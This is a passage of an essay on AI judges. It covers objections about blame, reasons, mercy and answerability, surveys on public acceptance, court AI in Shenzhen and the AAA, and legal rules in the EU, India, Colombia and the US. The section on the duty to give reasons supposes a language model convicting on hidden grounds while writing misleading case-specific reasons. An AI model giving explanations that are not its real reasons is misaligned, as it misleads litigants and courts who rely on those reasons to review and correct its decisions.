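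*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal is valuable for the ends it serves, and that AI judges may achieve those ends in another way. One such end is presumably to stop a privileged group from imposing punishments it will never face. Human judges need that restraint because they have friends, careers and a social class. A machine with no interests may not need it, but the people who control the machine do. A state could meet much of the objection by ensuring that the AI court also tries ministers and the staff of the company that built it.

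Existing courts do not always satisfy the principle that nobody may judge a defendant whose place they could never take. A citizen who decides asylum cases, for example, cannot be deported. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that this makes such hearings less democratic, which would help explain why AI courts begin with asylum cases in Mark Stasenko's story *The 28th*. The principle also implies that the human audience of *The Trials of Atlas* had no more right to try Atlas than Atlas would have had to try them.

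### The duty to give reasons

Courts usually have to explain their decisions. Reasons let the losing party check whether the court understood the argument, and an appeal court needs them to find mistakes. The duty also has a moral basis, and *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses two legal philosophers who explain it. Lon Fuller held that the distinctive feature of a court is that the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. A court that hears the manager's argument and then ignores it shows no such respect, even if its verdict is correct.

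Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, concludes that an AI system cannot be a judge, according to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court's power to bind people depends on a justification that is specific to the case, open to review, and written by a human judge who can defend it. Statistical systems find correlations across many cases, and even when their results are accurate, those correlations are not reasons for deciding a particular case. He would therefore let AI support a judge's decision but not replace it.

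A language model can easily write reasons specific to a case, but they may not be the reasons for its decision. It might convict the manager because the file resembles the files of people who were convicted, and then write three pages about the two complaints. The manager's lawyer could refute all three pages on appeal without addressing the actual cause of the verdict.

Human judges do this too. In the war-crimes experiment, a defendant's character seems to have influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it. Juries in the United States and England normally give no reasons, although Chakravarti regards the jury as essential to the legitimacy of criminal justice. Taken strictly, De Oliveira's requirement would count against juries, which other critics of AI judges most want to defend.

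A court could at least test an AI judge's stated reasons by rerunning the case with some evidence removed, just as it could rerun a case to test for racial bias. If the machine still convicted without the complaints in the file, the three pages it wrote about them would be misleading. The test is incomplete because pieces of evidence can matter in combination, and nobody can try every combination.

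Better methods of this kind would not satisfy De Oliveira, who requires a human author. Once the reasons are accurate, the remaining demand is for a person who stands behind them, which is closer to the objection about blame.

### Mercy

Suppose the manager is the only carer for a dying father. The manager deserves the six months, but a human judge might still suspend the sentence out of mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, hold that a humane legal system needs mercy, that judges are encouraged to show it by the possibility of changing places with the person they judge, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

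The claim that a machine cannot show mercy is easier to understand if mercy means punishing people less than they deserve when they have no right to leniency. A programmer could write a rule that suspends short sentences for anyone with a dying parent. But every offender who met those conditions would then be entitled to a suspended sentence, and the court would just be applying a more detailed law. A merciful judge has to feel the force of both the deserved punishment and the reason to spare someone, with no rule for choosing between them.

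The main reply is that mercy is often unfair. Judges probably find it easiest to pity people who resemble them, and a second, less likeable carer may go to prison. If the father's illness is a good reason for leniency, every offender in the same situation should benefit, and a machine can apply that reason consistently. If it isn't, the manager should not benefit either, and little seems lost if a machine cannot show mercy here.

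This dilemma is powerful, but it assumes that someone can identify all the good reasons in advance. A language model doesn't need a complete list, since it can respond to facts that nobody anticipated. But it may not do so. GPT-4o treated a defendant's good works as irrelevant even after being told in its instructions that real judges consider them. It may be safer to leave mercy to humans outside the court, as countries already do when a president or governor pardons a prisoner. But pardons are slow, and the manager's father might die before one was granted.

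### Answering to the public

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in June 2026 that judging is "an inherently human business". According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks a judge needs empathy with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that moral and emotional responses are part of the job. He wants courts to be open about any use of AI and believes public confidence depends on human decisions.

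Empathy can mean understanding what people feel or feeling it with them. Buckland recalls King Solomon, who proposed cutting a baby in half and gave it to the woman who would rather lose it than see it die. Solomon could do this by knowing how a mother would react, without sharing her terror. A language model may well have that kind of knowledge. If Sumption means that judges must also feel something, his argument depends on why the feeling matters, as the argument about mercy did.

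His concern with confidence and openness suggests a different objection, that a judge must be answerable to the public. Human judges sit in open court under their own names. They can be criticized, reversed on appeal, and removed for serious misconduct. None of this could embarrass an AI judge or give it a reason to be more careful.

Most legal systems limit how far judges answer to the public by making them hard to remove, so that an unpopular defendant can get a fair trial. The public needs mistakes to come to light and somebody to have the duty of correcting them. A state could provide this for an AI judge by publishing its error rates, allowing appeals to human judges and making a named official responsible for it.

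An official who can correct an AI judge can also tamper with it. Buckland describes software that North Macedonia introduced in 2010 to assign cases to judges at random, which should have prevented political interference. A court president was later found guilty of assigning politically important cases by hand. Tampering with an AI judge would be worse, since it could change verdicts in every court at once. Volokh's condition about hacking therefore has to cover the judge's administrators, and it is much harder to meet than it sounds.

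### Whether people accept AI judges

Sumption also predicts that people will not accept unfavourable decisions from a machine "as readily as they will accept them from a human being". Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had already tested something similar. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories each about a man called John Smith. In the first he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, in the second he is denied bail on a drugs charge, and in the third he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller has a heart attack during his robbery.

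The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision came about. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an understandable decision by 0.31. The average ratings for each story work out as follows:

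| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap appears to grow with the stakes, but the differences between the stories were not statistically significant. The kind of case affected participants' ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. They thought it fairer for an algorithm to give John the maximum prison sentence than for a human arbitrator to refuse him a refund.

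A second experiment in March 2021 used only the bail story, with 5,086 people, and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision by 0.30, whether a human or an algorithm decided. Together these roughly equal the gap, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could help where human officials now decide on paper with little explanation, but it would do less for the manager in the coach case, because a human criminal court would already hold a hearing.

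They also estimated why people preferred the human judge. Beliefs about the judge's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Feeling that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and feeling that John had a chance to speak accounted for 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. If they are roughly right, Sumption's prediction is correct but empathy is not the main reason, and the gap could shrink as more people believe that machines are accurate.

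Giving reasons can also make automated decisions seem fairer. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024; journal version 2026), Henning and Langenbach surveyed 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants saw only the decision, while others also saw an empty reference to the "applicable regulations", the general rule, or an explanation of how the rule applied to that person. The individual explanations made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but they helped automated ones more and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an AI system's own explanations would work as well or be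 true.

Adding a human has an even larger effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 7,651 participants in total, that compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a human's nominal approval makes a defective system look legitimate. The experiments suggest that the presiding judge in *The 28th* would reassure much of the public, even though he signs whatever he receives.

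In most of this research, participants judge a stranger's case. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, instead let people choose who would punish them. Four players each received 200 points, worth about €7.40, and could pay any amount into a shared fund that benefited everyone. Anyone who paid in less than the full 200 was penalized by losing points, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth person imposed the penalty. People who had paid in far too little tended to prefer the computer when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. They may have feared that a person, unlike a computer, would punish them in anger.

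Players generally rated human and computer punishers as equally fair, with one exception. When the punisher could impose either a mild or a severe penalty, players rated the mild one as fairer if a human had chosen it. But the computer in that version chose at random, so players may have valued a deliberate choice over luck. If an AI judge had considered their case before choosing the mild penalty, they might have rated it as somewhat fairer than one chosen at random.

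Most research on these attitudes comes from a few countries. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 were conducted only in the United States and one each in China and South Korea. Many of the studies also predate everyday use of chatbots, which may have changed what people imagine when they read the word "algorithm".

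### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

Governments have good reason to care about these ratings. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites earlier research which found that people who see a procedure as fair are more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate and to obey the law. If an AI court seemed unfair, the government might have to spend some of the court's savings on enforcing its orders.

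However, a court is legitimate if it has the right to punish, whether or not people regard it as legitimate. Many white Americans once accepted trials in which all-white juries convicted Black defendants, but their acceptance did not make those trials just. People can also be wrong to oppose a court, for instance when it protects an unpopular minority. A survey can therefore show whether people would resist an AI court, but not whether they would be right to do so.

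The experiments illustrate the difference. A minimal human review satisfied most participants, although it would hardly change the risk of an unjust sentence. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's stories, participants also had to trust that the algorithm was competent, and they did not face prison themselves.

Public opinion has some bearing on legitimacy, because citizens in a democracy should have a say in how their courts work. But that say comes from a public decision about whether to have AI judges, made by people who know how the system works. The fairness ratings people give after reading a short story are a poor substitute for that decision.

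### From a parking fine to a death sentence

The objection about blame hardly applies to a parking fine. Feinberg classed parking tickets as mere penalties rather than punishments because they express little or no condemnation. Role reversal is not much of a problem either, since the councillors who set the fine can be fined themselves. Mercy matters occasionally, as when a driver overstays because a passenger has collapsed, but a human who handles appeals can cancel the ticket.

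The duties to give reasons and to answer to the public still apply. A driver who wants to contest a ticket needs to know the time, the place and the rule. These facts are easy to state and check, but small automated penalties can go wrong on a large scale. Buckland cites an experiment in which programmers automated speed-limit enforcement, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same data. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that people earned the same amount all year. It wrongly demanded money from people with irregular work, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. Each demand might have looked minor, but the full harm took years to uncover.

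The objections based on role reversal and mercy become serious when a court can send someone to prison. The objection based on blame applies to somewhat lighter penalties too, because even a small fine for theft marks someone as a thief. Execution strengthens the demand for answerability, since no later inquiry can help the person who died. It also rules out later mercy. Duff's theory makes execution hard to justify whether a person or a machine orders it, because the dead cannot recognise a wrong or make amends.

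Improving the machine would address some of these objections. If researchers could show that an AI judge's stated reasons really produced its verdicts, the main objection left about reasons would be De Oliveira's insistence on a human author. A machine that responded sensibly to unforeseen hardship would weaken the objection about mercy, except for people who think mercy must be felt. Answerability depends more on the appeals, audits and officials around the machine than on the machine itself.

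To meet the objections about blame and role reversal, a machine would have to become a member of the community, with something of its own to lose. Greater accuracy would not be enough. As a member, it could stand trial, as Atlas does. But much of the case for AI judges is that they are cheap and never need rest, and a state could not simply assume it was entitled to make such a being work without pay or rest.

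## What courts delegate to AI now, and what the law allows

Most courts that use AI give it work that clerks used to do, such as summarising a file. Some let it draft the reasons for a judgment or recommend an outcome. At the extreme, a court could let AI decide a disputed case with no human review. Journalists have reported that courts in Estonia and China already do this, but official statements from both countries contradict those reports.

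### Research, summaries and routine orders

Herbert Dixon, a retired judge interviewed in ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*, says American judges routinely use AI to summarise documents, build timelines and draft administrative orders. He says they also use it to draft opinions. Nobody seems to know how many do. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters Institute survey, fewer than 10% of general courts used generative AI or planned to within a year, but judges can use a chatbot even if their court hasn't adopted one.

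Federal judges disagree about whether courts should use AI for their work. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting after errors appeared in one of his court's documents. He blamed the errors on a law student. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, routinely uses AI and trains other judges to do so. Congress has passed no law on the subject. *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?* (Mystal, 2026) argues that Congress may lack the power to pass one, since it cannot tell a judge's clerk how to do research.

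A summary can determine what the judge notices, even though the judge still decides the case. Suppose the manager in the invented coach case testified that an engineer had promised to fix the avatar. If the summary left this out, a judge who relied on it might never consider the manager's best defence.

### Draft judgments in Shenzhen

Courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, have gone much further. They had used their AI system in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). The report's main source is Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system since its early days.

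The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began developing its AI system with an AI company in 2023 and assigned 11 judges to the project full time. The developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on statutes, published judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions. The court began using the system for civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and now also uses it for criminal and administrative cases.

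In a typical case, the system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and identifies the points in dispute. It then suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, a feature the court considers most useful for inexperienced judges. The system drafts the reasons for the decision only after the judge has reached a preliminary decision. The judge then revises the draft and completes the judgment.

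The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, requires this division of labour. Its 2022 opinion on AI states that AI may not replace judges however far the technology develops, that judges may use its output only as a reference, and that responsibility for a judgment rests with the judge. Another of its opinions holds judges responsible for the quality of their cases for life.

The judge chooses the winner before the system drafts the reasons, so the draft cannot influence that choice. But the system has already summarised the facts and framed the dispute by then, and both can influence the judge. Courts are also expected to explain their decisions, and here the system writes the reasons for a conclusion the judge reached. Unless the judge rewrites them, they may have little to do with why the judge decided that way.

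Liu worries about a related effect, which he and other researchers call an "echo of bias". Judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong when they try to justify it in writing. A system that immediately supplies a well-organised argument for any decision removes that check, and the problem gets worse as the arguments get better. Liu told 第一财经 that there is not yet enough evidence for this. The courts could test for it by comparing how often judges abandon a preliminary decision with and without the system.

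The figure of 600,000 does not show how much the system contributed to each case. Judges who handle small loans have little use for the system because their cases need little reasoning, and some other judges find it weak in the most complicated cases. Liu thinks there is only a minor risk of the system inventing law, because it looks up statutes in an official database and Chinese judgments do not cite earlier cases as reasons.

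He expects the judge to keep the first and last steps for at least ten years, partly because he thinks AI is still far from able to assess complex evidence. That seems the weaker of his two reasons, given how quickly models have improved. His other reason is that Chinese law requires a person who can be held responsible, and that would still apply however much AI improved.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether the arrangement is working. Chinese courts published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, though the number rose to about 11 million by 2025. Liu wants the courts to publish every judgment. The Supreme People's Court has added the system's functions to its national platform and plans to extend them to all courts after testing them in 23.

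### Recommended outcomes and the AI arbitrator

In Shenzhen, the machine explains a decision that a human has already made. A system that recommends an outcome acts before the human decides. The risk scores that American courts consult are a limited example of such a system, because they estimate only one thing a judge may consider. The Bail Project counted more than 60 American jurisdictions that use a pretrial risk tool, according to the ABA Journal.

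The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers the nearest thing to an AI judge. The AAA is a private non-profit that administers arbitration, in which the parties agree by contract to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute, and the courts enforce the award. In November 2025 it introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. It developed the system from the reasoning in past construction awards, and experienced arbitrators corrected the results.

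Both parties must first agree to use the system. They submit their claims and documents, and the system summarises each side's position. The parties can then check whether the summaries are accurate. Litigants in court rarely get this opportunity before judgment. The system then analyses the issues and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes whatever seems wrong, and signs it.

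The AI arbitrator is therefore a decision aid, despite its name. How much the human contributes depends on how often arbitrators change the AI's result, and the AAA could settle the question by publishing that figure. Disagreeing with the AI may well be harder for an arbitrator who starts from a finished award than for a judge in Shenzhen who starts from the file.

The documents-only rule keeps the system away from disputes about who is lying. Requiring consent partly answers the objection that a machine has no standing to judge, because both sides chose it. That answer is stronger for two building companies than for the client in the coach case, who might have accepted an arbitration clause in the operator's terms of service without reading it. Consent would not help the manager, because a private contract cannot replace a criminal trial.

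Consenting to arbitration also limits a party's ability to challenge the result. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American court can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator's exceeding the powers the parties gave, but not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. If the AI arbitrator misreads a contract and the human misses the error, the loser will usually still have to pay, whereas a similar mistake by a trial judge would be a good ground for appeal.

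### The robot judges of Estonia and China

Mystal wrote in April 2026 that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims and that the Chinese government claims AI decides millions of cases a year. Both assertions have circulated for years.

Estonia has a semi-automated procedure for small debts, but it has never had a robot judge, as its justice ministry has made clear. Under the procedure, a creditor files a claim electronically, and the debtor can pay or object. An objection ends the procedure, and an ordinary court hears the case if the creditor wants to continue, so the software never has to decide who is right. German courts have processed undisputed debts by computer since the 1980s.

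These orders still matter, because a debtor who misses the letter may lose money on a claim that no human examined. They are the clearest example of court decisions in which software handles nearly every step. But the outcome depends on the debtor's failure to respond, not on any assessment of the evidence by the software.

For China, Mystal relies on press reports of a "holographic judge" and on figures from Beijing, where cases take 40 days on average, hearings last 37 minutes, and 98% of litigants accept the ruling. An efficient online court with human judges could produce the same figures, so they don't establish who made the decisions. The "millions" probably come from a 2019 announcement by Chinese courts that a service on the messaging app WeChat had handled more than three million cases and other procedures, such as filing a document online. The animated judge that Beijing's internet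 court introduced that year answered users' questions about how to bring a case.

The Supreme People's Court's rule against replacing judges is better evidence of what courts delegate to AI than the hologram is, though it doesn't prove that every overworked judge reads the AI's drafts. In December 2024, an official called another Chinese platform "a legal assistant of judges", according to the ABA Journal.

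### European law

The EU's AI Act regulates as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, gives the risk of bias, errors and opacity as the reason. It adds that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. This is the closest the Act comes to forbidding an AI judge, but a preamble cannot create a prohibition that the articles lack, and the article that lists banned practices does not mention judges.

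Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Courts that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it. There are exceptions for minor tasks, but the European Commission concludes that a system that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders, for example, is too close to the decision to qualify for any of them. Shenzhen's system would presumably be high-risk for the same reason. An AI arbitrator would also be high-risk if its awards had legal effects for the parties.

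None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also put the European Union's central AI Office in sole charge of supervising many products whose maker also built the underlying model, but made an exception for the administration of justice. If OpenAI sold a judge's assistant based on its own model, national authorities would have to check it.

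Older data protection law comes closer to a ban. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the automated decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and includes safeguards. For criminal cases, the equivalent is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

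Neither article forbids an AI judge outright. A parliament could authorise one for speeding fines, as long as drivers could ask for a human. In theory it could do the same for prison sentences, but it would have to persuade the courts that software can be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

In Mark Stasenko's story *The 28th*, a human judge signs every verdict, so a government could argue that the decisions are not "solely" automated. A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes that argument risky. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The case was about credit and the GDPR, but the same reasoning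 could apply to a guilt score that judges almost always followed.

### India's draft rules and Colombia's ruling

India has proposed the most explicit ban. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would prohibit any court from reaching a judgment, an order or a finding of fact through algorithms alone. AI could take part in deciding cases or sentencing only with human review, and judges would have to treat its output as advice and evaluate it independently. No authority could relax these prohibitions. The court published the draft in June 2026 and took comments until 15 July. The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still described it as a draft in late November.

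The draft would also ban courts outright from using AI to predict how a dispute will end or to produce risk scores of any kind, including scores for bail, reoffending or the credibility of a witness. A system like COMPAS, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult in *Loomis*, would be illegal in India even if the judge gave it little weight. But the draft also establishes a presumption in favour of responsible adoption of AI and lists permitted uses such as transcription, translation and legal research.

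Its rules are not fully consistent. An AI system could apparently recommend three years in prison, as long as the judge evaluated the recommendation independently, but it could not give the judge a prediction of how likely the offender was to reoffend. The recommended sentence may easily depend on an unstated prediction of that kind. Another provision requires officials to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but lets the responsible officer skip verification if the reasons are put in writing. An overworked court could come to rely on that exception, although it could not lawfully use it to let the machine decide alone.

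The draft covers courts, tribunals and statutory commissions, so private arbitration seems to fall outside it. N. V. Anjaria, a judge of India's Supreme Court, would apply the same limit to arbitration. He told a dispute resolution conference in September that AI "cannot be the decision-maker" in arbitration or any judicial process, according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026).

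In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge the family of an autistic child for treatment. He ruled for the child and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. In decision T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that his use of ChatGPT had not violated the parties' right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

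Colombia's Constitutional Court held that AI may not replace a judge in interpreting the facts, weighing the evidence or deciding the case. A judge who uses it must say so, check its answers and protect the parties' data. The ruling therefore forbids an AI judge but permits some decision aids. The court also ordered the body that administers the country's courts to issue guidelines. The order of events mattered, as it does in Shenzhen, because the court would have found it much harder to tell whose decision it was if the judge had asked ChatGPT first and then agreed with it.

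### American due process

American law has no comparable text. The Constitution forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which courts understand to include notice, a fair hearing and an impartial decision-maker. The accused also has a right to a jury in serious criminal cases, so a state could not let a machine return the verdict unless, at the very least, the defendant gave up that right. Federal judges are nominated by the president, confirmed by the Senate and hold office "during good behaviour", and it is hard to see how software could hold such an office.

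The answer is less certain for minor cases. In *North v. Russell* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld a Kentucky system in which people with no legal training tried minor offences and could send offenders to jail. It did so because a convicted person could have a completely new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. A state that wanted an AI traffic court could argue that offering a new trial before a human judge would make the court constitutional for the same reason. Opponents would reply that Kentucky's judges were still human beings whom a defendant could talk to.

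American due process thus probably forbids an AI judge in serious criminal cases and may permit one where little is at stake and a human rehearing is available. It allows decision aids within loose limits, as in *Loomis*. The closest precedent against a judge who merely signs an AI's decision is *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which involved an official accused of setting prices without considering the evidence himself. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The case was about a government department, but a litigant could fairly ask why a court should meet a lower standard.

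### Who answers when a court's AI errs

Every set of rules that reserves the decision for a human also makes that human responsible. India's draft is the most direct, placing accountability "exclusively" on the officer who used the AI and barring the defense that the system was opaque or had invented something. But an accountable judge may still not have to pay damages, because Indian statutes have long protected judges from civil claims over their judicial acts, and the draft gives way to other laws where they conflict.

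An American case tested this protection in August 2026. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada judge in his divorce. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI system had missed it and that the judge had never looked.

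This is weak evidence, since a hurried human or a simple text search could make the same mistake. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, points out that nothing in the federal court's decision supports the allegation that Parlade used AI. The court didn't need to find out, because it held that Phillips would lose even if the allegation was true.

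American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. They lose it only if the act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a judge who delegates all of her decision to a machine performs no judicial act. The court looked at the kind of act and dismissed the claim permanently, because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before Judge Parlade, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside her chambers.

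The ruling prevents the losing party from recovering damages from a judge who hands a decision to AI, but it does not authorize judges to do so. Immunity protects judges from defending themselves against every disappointed litigant, and it would achieve little if a litigant could avoid it simply by alleging that a machine wrote the order. The drawback is that it also covers a judge who really did delegate everything. Judicial immunity does not extend to crimes. In the case of Hannah Dugan, a Wisconsin judge, a federal magistrate judge rejected the argument that judges share the president's immunity from prosecution, as All Rise News' *Judges don't have Trump-like criminal immunity, court finds* reports.

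Phillips's proper remedy was an appeal or a writ (an order from a higher court), and his argument might have been more effective there. If nobody decided his motions, a higher court could send them back to someone who would. An appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut did something similar in October 2025. It annulled a robbery conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge after noticing that the judgment still contained a chatbot's remark that a passage was ready to copy and paste.

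Few judges leave such clear evidence of delegation. In a later round of the *Morgan* litigation, in 1941, the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the official about how he had reached his decision, and courts protect judges' deliberations in the same way. An American litigant may therefore have a good argument against delegation but no way to prove that it happened. This makes duties to disclose AI use more valuable than they look. India's draft would require courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with their case.

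A court can also correct its own errors. Judge Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case in July 2025, after a lawyer pointed out that it contained quotations that did not exist. This is the quickest remedy, but it works best for errors that anyone can look up. Mistakes in how an AI system weighs evidence are harder to find.

Someone jailed because of a faulty score might sue the company that supplied the system for negligence or for selling a defective product. The company's best defence would be that the judge made the decision. Where the law requires judges to evaluate AI output independently, the company can say that it relied on them to do so, so this safeguard can help the company even when it fails. The company might also claim a share in the judge's immunity, as some people who carry out tasks for a court can.

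European product liability law would offer limited help to someone wrongly imprisoned. The EU's revised directive treats software as a product, but it compensates only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not cover a year in prison itself, so the prisoner would need to show a medically recognised psychological injury or rely on national law. Many countries pay compensation from public funds when a court overturns a conviction, and this may be a more realistic source of money.

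There is little case law on AI suppliers so far. In July 2026 a judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit that arose after a court referred a lawyer for discipline over AI errors in her brief. *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the court officials were immune and that the judge declined to hear the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI. A state court could still consider such claims, though this case concerned a lawyer's errors rather than a court's.

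Under India's draft, a company that sells AI to a court would have to agree by contract to indemnify the court for harm caused by defects. The contract would also have to divide liability for harm to litigants. The indemnity protects the court rather than the person harmed, but a litigant harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that used the system for any order that court thought appropriate. The draft also preserves the litigant's other legal claims.

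If a judge convicted the manager in the coach case based on a false AI summary, the manager's first step would be to appeal. In the United States, the judge would be immune from suit, and the AI's supplier would blame the judge. The client injured by the avatar can at least sue the operator, but a person injured by a court's AI may be able to get compensation only from the state.

### The court in *Mercy*

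India's draft rules would bar Judge Maddox in *Mercy* from deciding guilt or passing sentence, because no human makes either decision in her court. The rules are less clear about her guilt score, because the draft defines a risk score as an estimate of someone's future behaviour, and the guilt score concerns a past murder. A human judge could perhaps receive it as advice, unless it depended on scoring a witness's credibility or the court could not explain it. The draft does not cover execution, which Indian law permits in some cases.

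Colombia's Constitutional Court would object to Maddox weighing the evidence as well as to her verdict. The country's constitution also prohibits the death penalty.

In the EU, the Law Enforcement Directive would bar the verdict unless a law authorised it and gave the accused a right to human intervention, which Chris Raven never has. From December 2027, the AI Act would require human oversight of the system but would not ban the score. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights would stop the trial sooner, because it forbids the death penalty and guarantees a lawyer and the presumption of innocence. Raven therefore could not be made to argue his score down on his own.

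The film is set in Los Angeles, so the US Constitution would give Raven the right to a jury and a lawyer, and would require the prosecution to prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The film's procedure reverses that burden by killing him if he proves nothing within 90 minutes. The automatic death sentence is also unconstitutional. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the mandatory penalty for first-degree murder, because whoever passes sentence must be able to consider the individual offender. Raising the threshold from 92% to 99.9% would fix neither problem.

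Of these features, the Constitution is least clear about the lack of an appeal. The Supreme Court held in 1894 that the Constitution does not guarantee an appeal, even in a serious criminal case, but the modern Court has relied on appeals as a safeguard when upholding death penalty laws. The compulsory cloud of private recordings would face a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

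No ordinary statute could remove the right to a jury or the burden of proof. Stasenko's story *The 28th* treats this more carefully than the film does, because its fictional country has to amend its Constitution before machines can replace juries.
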